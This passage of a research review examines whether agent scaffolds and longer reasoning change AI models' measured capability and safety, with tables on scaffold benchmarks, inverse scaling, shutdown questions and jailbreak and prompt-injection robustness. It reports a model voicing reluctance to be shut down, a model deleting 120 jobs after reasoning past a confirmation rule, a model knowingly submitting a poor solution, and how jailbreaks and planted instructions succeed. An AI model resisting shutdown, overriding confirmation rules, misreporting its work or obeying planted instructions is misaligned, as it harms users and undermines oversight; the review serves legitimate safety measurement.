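| Kind | Example | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of use compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | about the same |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which asks the model to reason step by step | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | 10 times |
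| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier that picks from 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | about the same |

Chain of thought and LATS support premise 1 most directly because they need no training, whereas Toolformer and the data example change the model's weights. The gains are also task-specific. For example, Toolformer had access to a translation system but showed no significant improvement in translation.

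Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other people's papers rather than running their own experiments, and those researchers had reasons to choose benchmarks that favoured their methods. The models in a comparison sometimes differed in architecture or training data. The figure for LATS also depends on an outside guess that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5.

Their two estimates for chain of thought show how much such numbers can depend on the models used. The figure of about 9 comes from Google's PaLM models. The largest was trained on too little data for its size, so the extra compute spent on it improved it less than it should have, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from other models, the CEG was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse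 than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless.

CEG has a more basic problem with agents. If a task requires running code or browsing the web, a model without tools may fail no matter how much training it has had, in which case no finite C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues also left out benchmarks that measure alignment, safety or fairness because they were interested in capability, so one cannot tell from their figures whether an enhancement changes behaviour the way more training would. For agents, they recommended comparing scaffolds on the same tasks, but little such data existed in 2023.

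### Two comparisons from 2026

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard later supplied such data, recording accuracy and cost for many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues used its results for 18 models. Their usual baseline was the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They compared it mainly with specialist scaffolds for particular benchmarks.

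In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about one hundredth of the cost. The differences were clearest on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices at a fixed level of performance normally fall about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal about two years of progress.

Most of the specialist scaffolds improved accuracy, but not for every model. On GAIA, whose questions call for web searches and reading files, switching to a specialist research scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, while others lost accuracy, cost more, or both. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order in the GAIA ranking after the switch. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code consistently raised accuracy and lowered cost.

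METR tested whether commercial coding agents do better than its own scaffolds. It had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of action and result, and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR measured the time horizon at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI used 80%.

To allow for chance, METR recalculated the horizons many times on random resamples of its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been better, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR also considered whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary result.

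METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests leave the agent to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

### Why the results differ

The two comparisons have different baselines. The specialist scaffolds were compared with one general-purpose scaffold that had to serve several benchmarks. METR's baselines were probably harder to beat, because each commercial agent was compared with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit its model. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds would have looked far better still against a baseline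 without tools. A size sweep such as Canale's calls for that baseline, because it tests models with no scaffold. A tie between ReAct and Claude Code doesn't show how much either adds to a bare model.

The outcome measures differ as well, and scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the scaffold Goose solved 48% of the tasks and OpenCode solved 50%, but OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose about 28,000. A researcher could therefore report a fortyfold difference or no significant difference from the same runs, depending on whether they measured tokens per solved task or the share of tasks solved. Vats and Golev suggest that some of the gap in tokens may come from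 differences in how the scaffolds count them.

Liu and Han explain where the cost comes from. On every step, the scaffold sends an opening block of instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the conversation so far. If the opening block has P tokens and each step adds h tokens to the conversation, the model reads a total of

nP + h · n(n − 1)/2

tokens over n steps, provided that the scaffold never shortens the conversation. The second term grows with the square of n, so a few extra steps can cost more than a long set of instructions. Claude Code's opening block has 16,600 tokens, while that of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, has only 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Claude Code took 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent took 141. If each step had added 1,000 tokens in both, the totals would have been about 7 million and 10 million. In the actual runs, too, the scaffold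 with the shortest instructions used the most tokens.

Different definitions of cost also explain an apparent contradiction in the leaderboard data. Kapoor and colleagues found that the generalist scaffold was cheaper to run than the specialist one in 20 of 24 comparisons, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of reaching a given accuracy. A scaffold that is cheaper to run can still cost more by the second measure if it needs a much more expensive model to reach the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues' graphs draw one curve for each scaffold through its most cost-effective results, whichever model produced them, so a hundredfold gap between two curves may compare results from different models.

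Scaffolds can help more on some tasks than on others. A scaffold for CORE-Bench can include instructions for reproducing papers, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such scaffolds may fit their benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere. METR's tasks are much more varied, so it is harder to tailor a scaffold to them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, also found large differences after running five models in three scaffolds, with a gap of up to 28 percentage points for a single model, Claude Opus 4.7. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different web tools.

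Starace had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the scaffolds that made the model plan first may have replaced some of the missing reasoning. Liu and Han found that turning off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. The effect of reasoning can therefore depend on the scaffold, and measuring each one separately may not predict their combined effect.

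Some reported scaffold effects are due to chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome on 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in three other scaffolds and found that none of them raised the pass rate above that of mini-SWE-agent.

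Some effects were too large to dismiss as chance, but they depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set. It led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. Like METR, Liu and Han found no scaffold that was generally better, and like Gundlach and colleagues, they found effects that helped some models and hurt others.

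### What remains unexplained

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffold choice explained more of the variation in accuracy than model choice, after allowing for price and benchmark. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and colleagues found the opposite when they compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Part of the reason may be that better models usually cost more, so allowing for price removes some of the difference between models. Nobody has reanalysed both sets of results in the same way to check this.

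Studies also disagree about whether particular scaffolds are reliably better at particular tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score, and gives an 84% probability that these task-specific differences are larger between scaffolds than between models. Liu and Han found no such pattern with two Qwen models. When they repeated their runs, most of the tasks that only one scaffold had solved were no longer solved by that scaffold alone. Their test had only 12 informative cases, and the answer may also differ between benchmarks.

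Claude Code's results are the most puzzling. With Claude models, it performed exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard, but it was no better than ReAct in METR's tests, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it had at most a small lead in Liu and Han's. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code, making the models and the scaffold well suited to each other. That should have helped in all three studies, unless the benefit depends on the kind of task. A direct test would be to run the same Claude model on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code, ReAct and the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, several times each and with equal budgets.

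## Inverse scaling as reasoning gets longer

Extra computation usually makes a system more capable, but on some tasks a model becomes less accurate as it reasons longer. Researchers call this inverse scaling in test-time compute, after the older finding that larger models do worse than smaller ones on certain tasks. Gema and colleagues built tasks to bring out the effect, then asked the same models safety questions. Each model's weights stayed the same, so the study directly tests premise 2 for reasoning length.

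### How the study varied reasoning length

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025. Three came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three had public weights (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1).

In the controlled set-up, the prompt told Claude and the open models how much to reason. It gave a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, a keyword such as "think harder", and an instruction to use every token. At a budget of zero, it told the model not to think. The researchers could not turn off reasoning in OpenAI's models, so they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They ran each question three times per budget and plotted the average accuracy at each budget against the average number of reasoning tokens the model actually wrote.

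In the natural setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but mentioned no budget. The researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and averaged across all questions at each rank. Every question contributes one answer to each rank, so hard questions are no more common in the longest rank than in the shortest.

A third, "cautioned" set-up gave budgets but told the model that it did not need to use them up.

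### Counting, grades and puzzles

The counting questions are trivial, but they have irrelevant material in the middle. One mentions an apple and an orange, adds a riddle that gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer to every question is two. The researchers generated 2,500 questions with one to five mathematical distractors like this riddle, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code instead.

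In the regression task, the model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, using facts such as hours of sleep, hours of study and level of stress. In the real data, study hours have the strongest correlation with the grade, at 0.73. The prompt includes 0, 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades.

The third task consists of 200 "zebra puzzles". Each gives clues about several people and their properties, and the model has to work out, for example, which position the designer occupies. Gema and colleagues estimate that the largest puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve without a mistake. The limit was 16,000 reasoning tokens, which should be enough to finish.

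The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer in the three models that the paper discusses most fully.

| Task | Set-up | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Controlled | fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | stayed near 100% | no clear trend |
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Natural | similar fall | slight fall | fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
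| Counting, Python distractors | Controlled | fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | rose, but stayed below Opus 4 | no clear trend |
| Counting, Python distractors | Natural | smaller fall | rose with one distractor, otherwise noisy | no clear trend |
| Grades, no examples | Controlled | fell | little change | fell |
| Grades, no examples | Natural | no clear trend | no clear trend | no clear trend |
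| Zebra puzzles | Controlled | rose, fell, then recovered | noisy, but rose on the largest grids | unclear |
| Zebra puzzles | Natural | fell | fell | fell the most |

R1's entry for the controlled puzzles is unclear because the paper's main text reports a pronounced fall, while its appendix reports a flat or noisy trend.

The written reasoning gives some idea of how the counting errors arise. A model typically works on the distractor first, considers the simple answer, then returns to the distractor and gets the question wrong. OpenAI's models mostly ignored distractors but had trouble with questions that resembled a famous puzzle. One such question borrows the wording of the birthday paradox (in a room of n people, there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday) but asks how many rooms there are. In the controlled set-up, o3 did better on these questions when they also contained distractors.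 Gema and colleagues think the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 was less likely to apply the complicated solution that goes with it.

On the grades task, longer reasoning made Opus 4's predictions depend less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model other students' grades removed the decline in every model except o3-mini, so the harm depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning.

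These tasks were all designed to elicit inverse scaling, and the study also found many cases without it. Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no inverse scaling on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, one of which includes irrelevant information. However, their answers used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens, so these results provide little evidence about very long reasoning. On the counting questions, distractors about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The study shows that longer reasoning can do harm, but doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

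### Whether length causes the errors

A serious weakness of the natural set-up is that a model may write more because it is stuck, in which case confusion causes both the length and the wrong answer. Comparing answers to the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for differences between attempts.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that a model gets stuck on 20% of its attempts, and that these attempts are always wrong and always longer than the others. Out of five attempts, the shortest is wrong only if all five got stuck, which has a probability of

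0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%.

The longest is wrong if even one of them got stuck, which has a probability of

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

The plot would fall from nearly 100% to 33% even though length had no effect on accuracy. R1's drop from 70% to 30% could have arisen this way, and R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the budget themselves.

The controlled set-up avoids the problem because the researchers choose the budget before the model can get stuck. But Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual reasoning length. The request also changes the prompt. Telling a model to use every token might push it to look for complications in a question that has none, in which case the instruction would cause some of the drop in accuracy.

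In the cautioned set-up, where the prompt told the models they could stop early, all three Claude models still got worse at counting with mathematical distractors. But Opus 4's performance dropped less on the Python version than it had under the stricter prompt, and both Claude 4 models' performance dropped less on the grades task. The instruction to use every token therefore probably explains part of the drop, but not all of it.

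Claude's decline on the mathematical counting questions is therefore the best-supported result, since it appeared in all three set-ups. The evidence from the puzzles is much weaker. All nine models got worse in the natural set-up, but most improved or showed no clear trend in the controlled one. Gema and colleagues suggest that models explore without focus when no reasoning budget is stated, and that stating one may limit this. Their examples support that explanation, because the shortest solutions worked through the clues systematically, while the longest tried every arrangement and second-guessed earlier deductions. However, a model that was already failing to solve the puzzle would also produce long, doubtful text.

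Later studies also report overthinking, though many also leave it unclear whether longer reasoning causes the errors. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, found that each additional token helps less as budgets grow, and that longer reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers. The best length varied with the difficulty of the problem. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with length, then falls as the output becomes unstable and repetitive. It also describes work by Zeng and colleagues, who found that models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising it, with the word "Wait" appearing in proportion to the length. Revision could plausibly explain the fall in accuracy, since each revision is another chance to lose a right answer, as often happened with the revision model of Snell and colleagues.

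Agarwal and colleagues report the largest difference. They divided the answers of Qwen3-235B, used as a non-reasoning model, at the median length. On the easier half of the problems, the short answers were right 90% of the time and the long ones 52%. On the harder half, the figures were 51% and 20%. Each half still contains a range of difficulty, so the gap may be largely due to harder problems getting longer answers.

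Agarwal and colleagues also varied how many partial solutions beam search keeps. With R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the number went above two. This is also inverse scaling in test-time compute, but overthinking need not be the cause, because a faulty scorer can mislead a search even when every chain of reasoning is sound. Hariri and colleagues warn that studies become hard to compare when researchers treat such different methods as a single "budget".

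### Questions about being switched off

For the safety part of the study, Gema and colleagues used 15 sets of human-written multiple-choice questions from the Perez collection. The topics include seeking power or wealth, coordinating with other AI systems, and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let developers change the system's goals. The score is the share of answers that match the behaviour developers would want.

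The Survival Instinct set has 953 questions. In one, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must answer that it is or is not okay with this. In the controlled set-up, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that showed a willingness to be turned off fell from 60% with the least reasoning to 47% with the most. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for R1.

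Gema and colleagues focused on Survival Instinct because its trends were clear. Most results on the 15 sets were flat or noisy, but o3-mini got worse on a set about preferring immediate rewards to later ones. Several models also scored lower on corrigibility once they began to reason, though reasoning for longer made little further difference.

Fifteen sets and nine models make 135 combinations, so the clearest trend among them may be a fluke. Sonnet 4's fall from 60% to 47% is too large to be explained that way. If each of the 953 questions is counted once, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so the fall is nearly six standard errors. o3's rise is only about two standard errors, and a few changes of that size would turn up by chance among so many combinations. Both calculations treat the questions as independent, so both results are less certain if Survival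 Instinct is as repetitive as the Perez sycophancy items that Canale used.

The fall is harder to interpret. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described some reluctance about being shut down, while questioning whether the reluctance was genuine or simulated. But with 1,024 tokens it already acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate, in drier and more practical terms. Turning reasoning on may therefore account for much of the change, with additional length mainly making the language more emotional. However, Gema and colleagues describe the downward trend as consistent.

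The answer format also matters, because a model that writes several paragraphs of mixed feelings still has to choose A or B. In one example from the paper, Sonnet 4 chose the "not okay" answer on the grounds that it conveyed its mixed reaction more honestly. Choosing that answer is different from resisting shutdown. A system could object to being switched off and cooperate anyway, or claim not to mind and then interfere, and a multiple-choice question would not reveal either. The prompt also told the model to spend thousands of tokens on a question about its feelings, an unusual request that might well produce introspection that normal use would not.

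Gema and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning may bring out preferences that do not show in short answers, but it may equally create them as the model elaborates on its own earlier sentences. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, but premise 2 does not depend on which is right. With the weights fixed, changing the request for reasoning changed the measured behaviour by 13 points. Someone who had tested Sonnet 4 only without reasoning would have overestimated its score at long budgets, though the same test would have worked well for R1 and for most of the other question sets. Premise 2 therefore holds for some combinations of model and behaviour and fails, at least approximately, for many others. Because o3 moved in the opposite direction to Sonnet 4, a researcher cannot correct a size sweep with one general adjustment for reasoning length.

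### Tasks that get worse with model size

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) presents the resulting collection, which can be used to test premise 3. If longer reasoning had the same effect as a larger model, performance on these tasks should also decline as reasoning gets longer.

Gema and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of these tasks in the controlled set-up. One task redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and checks whether the model uses the new value. Another, called Memo Trap, asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase. A third asks whether a bet was a good one, after examples that encourage judging the bet by its outcome.

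Most of the trends were flat or positive. With longer reasoning, all three models got better at copying an ungrammatical sentence without correcting it. On a logic task, all three stayed above 98% at every length. On Memo Trap, o4-mini and o3 improved, but Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, by about the same amount at every length. Gema and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning fail for different reasons.

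This is the study's most relevant finding for size sweeps. A researcher who knew only the size trends for these nine tasks, and assumed that longer reasoning has the same effect as a larger model, would have predicted a decline on all of them. The lack of a decline is informative because several scores were close to 100%, with little room to rise but plenty of room to fall.

However, the size trends came from language models of 2022 and 2023, most of which wrote no long reasoning, while the length trends came from three reasoning models of 2025. McKenzie reports that on some tasks, scores fall as models grow and then rise again at larger sizes. If scores on the tasks compared here had already begun to rise again before models reached the size of Sonnet 4 or o3, then greater size and longer reasoning would both help, and the two trends would no longer conflict. Testing this requires varying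 both size and reasoning length within one model family. The tasks also measure accuracy, so they support premise 3 only by analogy for behaviour such as sycophancy or accepting shutdown.

Gema and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more prone to overthinking, because R1's performance declined more than that of the two smaller open models on the mathematical counting questions in the natural set-up. But the three models were also trained differently, and the researchers ran R1 in a compressed form, with weights stored at 4 bits of precision, while using the full version of Qwen3.

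Size and length may also be entangled in a way that a sweep would conceal. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked for problems on which small models beat large ones, using the gap

Δ = (average accuracy of the small models) − (average accuracy of the large models).

A positive Δ means that the problem shows inverse scaling with size. The study then compared how much the two groups wrote, to test whether the large models were overthinking. Its main result, stated in the title, is that a limit on length can reverse the ranking. On such problems, an apparent effect of size would partly be an effect of length. A sweep that gives every model the same prompt but doesn't limit how much they write does not hold test-time compute fixed. Canale's study avoids this because its models write nothing.

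### What developers reported by effort setting in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes informal feedback from people who tried the model before release. External users reported that it sometimes performed worse at higher effort settings. Anthropic staff described loops in which the model kept reconsidering its answer or rechecking things it had already verified, especially at higher effort. Anthropic cautions that some of this feedback did not match its more precise measurements.

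Two secondary accounts of earlier Claude models report similar results. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that higher effort can help that model but often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. If so, that would matter for honesty as well as accuracy, because a user can act on a confident mistake more easily than on an admission of ignorance. AllThings.How lists Claude Opus 4.7's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and they rise from 43.0% at low effort to 55.4% at the second-highest setting, then fall to 54.7% at the maximum. The 0.7-point drop could easily be chance on a test of a few thousand questions, so the scores show a plateau more than a decline.

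Results for misaligned behaviour at each effort level are harder to find. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 automated audit sessions, in which a second model set up scenarios, some with real tools in a sandbox, and looked for bad conduct. The auditing model could change the effort setting during a session, but Anthropic's charts average the misalignment scores over all sessions, so they would not show a difference between low and high effort. The audit does measure unprompted self-preserving behaviour, which is much closer to conduct than a Survival Instinct answer. Opus 5 scored about as well as or better than earlier Claude models on that measure.

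One session illustrates how reasoning could contribute to a bad action by explaining away a rule. The system had reminded Opus 5 that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn. In its private reasoning, the model quoted the reminder but decided that an earlier request to clean up a batch of jobs was enough authorisation. It then deleted 120 of them. This is a single case, and the model might have deleted the jobs just as readily without reasoning.

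Anthropic gives separate results with and without reasoning for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Without additional safeguards, reasoning made Claude Opus 4.8 less vulnerable in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded in 7.0% of attempts with reasoning and 17.4% without it. It made the model more vulnerable in browser tasks, where attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with reasoning and 17.8% without it. For Opus 5, the differences were below one percentage point in both settings. These figures only compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't measure the effect of longer reasoning.

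## Refusal and resistance to attack as reasoning gets longer

Developers usually worry more about a model's conduct than about attitudes it expresses, such as Claude Sonnet 4's changing answers about being switched off. They want a model to refuse harmful requests and keep to its instructions, even under attack. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain help that the model would normally refuse, and prompt injection, which tries to divert the model from its instructions. Several groups have measured resistance to both while changing only how long the model reasons. Some found that longer reasoning increases resistance, and others found that it reduces it.

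### Tasks with a clear rule

The best-known positive result comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers requested more reasoning effort without training the models against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42. For any fixed strength of attack, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The same happened in most versions of a browsing task, in which a web page held both the answer to a question and planted instructions.

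The attacks' success rate did not always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, worked at moderate ones and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think that the model lacked the computation to do what the attacker wanted at the lowest levels. An experimenter who compared only the lowest and moderate levels would have concluded that reasoning makes the model less safe.

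Tong Wu, Chong Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in open models. They tested 12 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the limit and prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions in about 35% of cases at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. Its success rate at protecting a secret key rose from about 60% to 80%. The researchers attribute the gains to their prompts, which stated explicitly what to ignore or protect, so that longer reasoning gave a model more opportunity to notice the rule and apply it. Part of the gain may also come from the low starting point, since a model stopped after 100 tokens may not have finished reasoning.

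Requesting more reasoning is different from observing that a model reasoned for a long time. At every requested level except the lowest, Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. Long reasoning is similarly hard to interpret in Gema and colleagues' natural set-up, because a model may reason for longer when it is already having difficulty. Attackers can also influence the length, so a model does not always use the budget that a developer requests. Some prompts made o1-mini reason less and become easier to attack, though they worked less well on o1-preview.

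Zaremba and colleagues contrast their results with earlier findings on training compute. In one study they cite, models with more pretraining did worse on jailbreak tests. In another, larger models were only slightly and unreliably more robust. If those findings hold for comparable attacks, the trend with model size would have poorly predicted the effect of longer reasoning. That would support premise 3, but the studies used different models and tests.

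### Refusing harmful requests

People can disagree about whether a reply gives dangerous help, so it is harder to score than an arithmetic answer. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with 35 known jailbreaks, and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request. The score improved almost steadily with more reasoning, but an automated attacker that could learn from its failures over as many as 25 attempts soon succeeded at every level of reasoning.

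The researchers attribute this second result to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request, so an informative answer might not break OpenAI's rules. The grader still compared the answer with the original request and could count it as a failure. More reasoning by the model cannot correct grading errors or gaps in the rules.

In another test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried these prompts at the other levels.

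| Requested reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The averages are rough because each level has only 20 successes. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the gap between 11.0 and 22.6 would be about two standard errors. The prompts from other levels also worked less often as reasoning increased, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

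Tong Wu and colleagues found no such benefit in open models. On a benchmark of unsafe requests in 45 categories, refusal rates changed little as the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. For example, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of requests at every budget. Premise 2 therefore fails, at least approximately, for these models and requests.

### Requests whose harm must be inferred

Reasoning helps much more when the request does not state its harmful purpose. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, took 100 harmful requests and rewrote them so that a model had to combine information from a text to discover the aim. An automated judge then rated each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the reply fulfilled the harmful aim. Their safety ratio is

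SR = (replies scoring below 5) / (all replies).

Partial or incompetent harmful answers also count as safe, so the ratio is not quite a refusal rate. The table shows how the ratio changed with reasoning effort in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

| Effort | gpt-oss-120b, no surrounding text | gpt-oss-120b, 64,000-token text | gpt-oss-20b, 16,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 7% |
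| Medium | 91% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 92% | 63% | 76% |

The low-effort figures for gpt-oss-120b contain an error. Fu and colleagues report an average of 27.0% over three text lengths, but the scores for two of those lengths, 72% and 12%, would give an average of 28% even if the third were zero. A correction of that size is unlikely to reverse the trend, and the smaller model shows the same pattern.

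The failures at low effort were mostly failures to recognise harm. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-20b combined the information without identifying the result as harmful in 72.7% of all low-effort replies, compared with 13.0% at high effort. In a smaller group of replies, it gave a warning and then complied. The model could combine the information, since it did so in 95% to 100% of cases when the researchers built harmless requests the same way. At high effort, its reasoning averaged about 3,900 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so the large gain came from an amount of reasoning that is small by current standards.

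### Where reasoning lowers refusal

A paper from September 2026 makes the opposite case. Yu-Hang Wu, Yu-Jie Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, report that alignment "collapses" as reasoning gets longer. Their main measure, the Alignment Loss Rate, compares a model's accuracy on ordinary questions, A(L), with its accuracy after someone adds distracting text, A′(L). Here L is the limit on reasoning tokens:

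ALR(L) = (A(L) − A′(L)) / A(L) × 100%.

On a set of logic questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The paper's text gives a rise from 3.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-14B, but those figures match its results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a mathematics test. The accuracies it lists for Qwen3-14B on the logic questions imply a larger rise, from about 2.4% to 12.4%.

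Despite its name, the measure concerns distraction in logic and mathematics, not refusal or intentions. It can rise even when the model answers more questions correctly. Qwen3-8B answered 53.7% of the distracted logic questions correctly without reasoning and 58.1% with it.

For example, suppose a model without reasoning solves 20 of 100 problems, all of them easy, and adding distracting text makes it fail one of them, a loss of 5%. With reasoning, it also solves 20 harder problems, and the distracting text makes it fail one easy problem and five hard ones. The loss rate triples to 15%, although the model still loses only one of the easy problems and now solves 34 problems despite the distraction, up from 19.

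The same paper contains better evidence about safety. The researchers measured how often models refused 520 harmful requests with reasoning switched off and then on, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They sent each request both plainly and through three published jailbreaks.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | GLM-4.6, off | GLM-4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
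| First jailbreak | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| Second jailbreak | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Third jailbreak | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

Both models refused less often under every jailbreak when they reasoned. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell by 35 points, far too much to be chance, and its weights did not change, so this result directly supports premise 2. A test that used only plain requests would not have shown this drop.

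These figures compare reasoning with no reasoning. The evidence that longer reasoning does further harm is weaker. Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues studied length by adding text to prompts to encourage ordinary models to reason before answering. The models usually refused less often, but the drop was not proportional to the extra output. Under one jailbreak, Llama2-13B wrote 27 more tokens on average and refused 26 percentage points less often, while under another, Qwen3-14B wrote about 500 more tokens and refused 2 points less often. The added text may have weakened refusal in some way other than by lengthening the reasoning.

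*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) varies the length more directly by capping the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate fell fairly steadily from its highest point, at about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, to its lowest, with no reasoning. On a second benchmark, the rate stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only when the model reasoned very little or not at all.

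That second pattern helps reconcile the results for Qwen3-8B. Tong Wu and colleagues, who found a flat refusal rate, always gave the model at least 100 tokens of reasoning and used direct requests without elaborate jailbreaks. Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning and also found almost no change on plain requests. Switching reasoning on may therefore matter more than extending it, as it did on Gema and colleagues' corrigibility questions, but the steady trend on StrongREJECT shows that this is not a general rule.

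### When an attacker can read the reasoning

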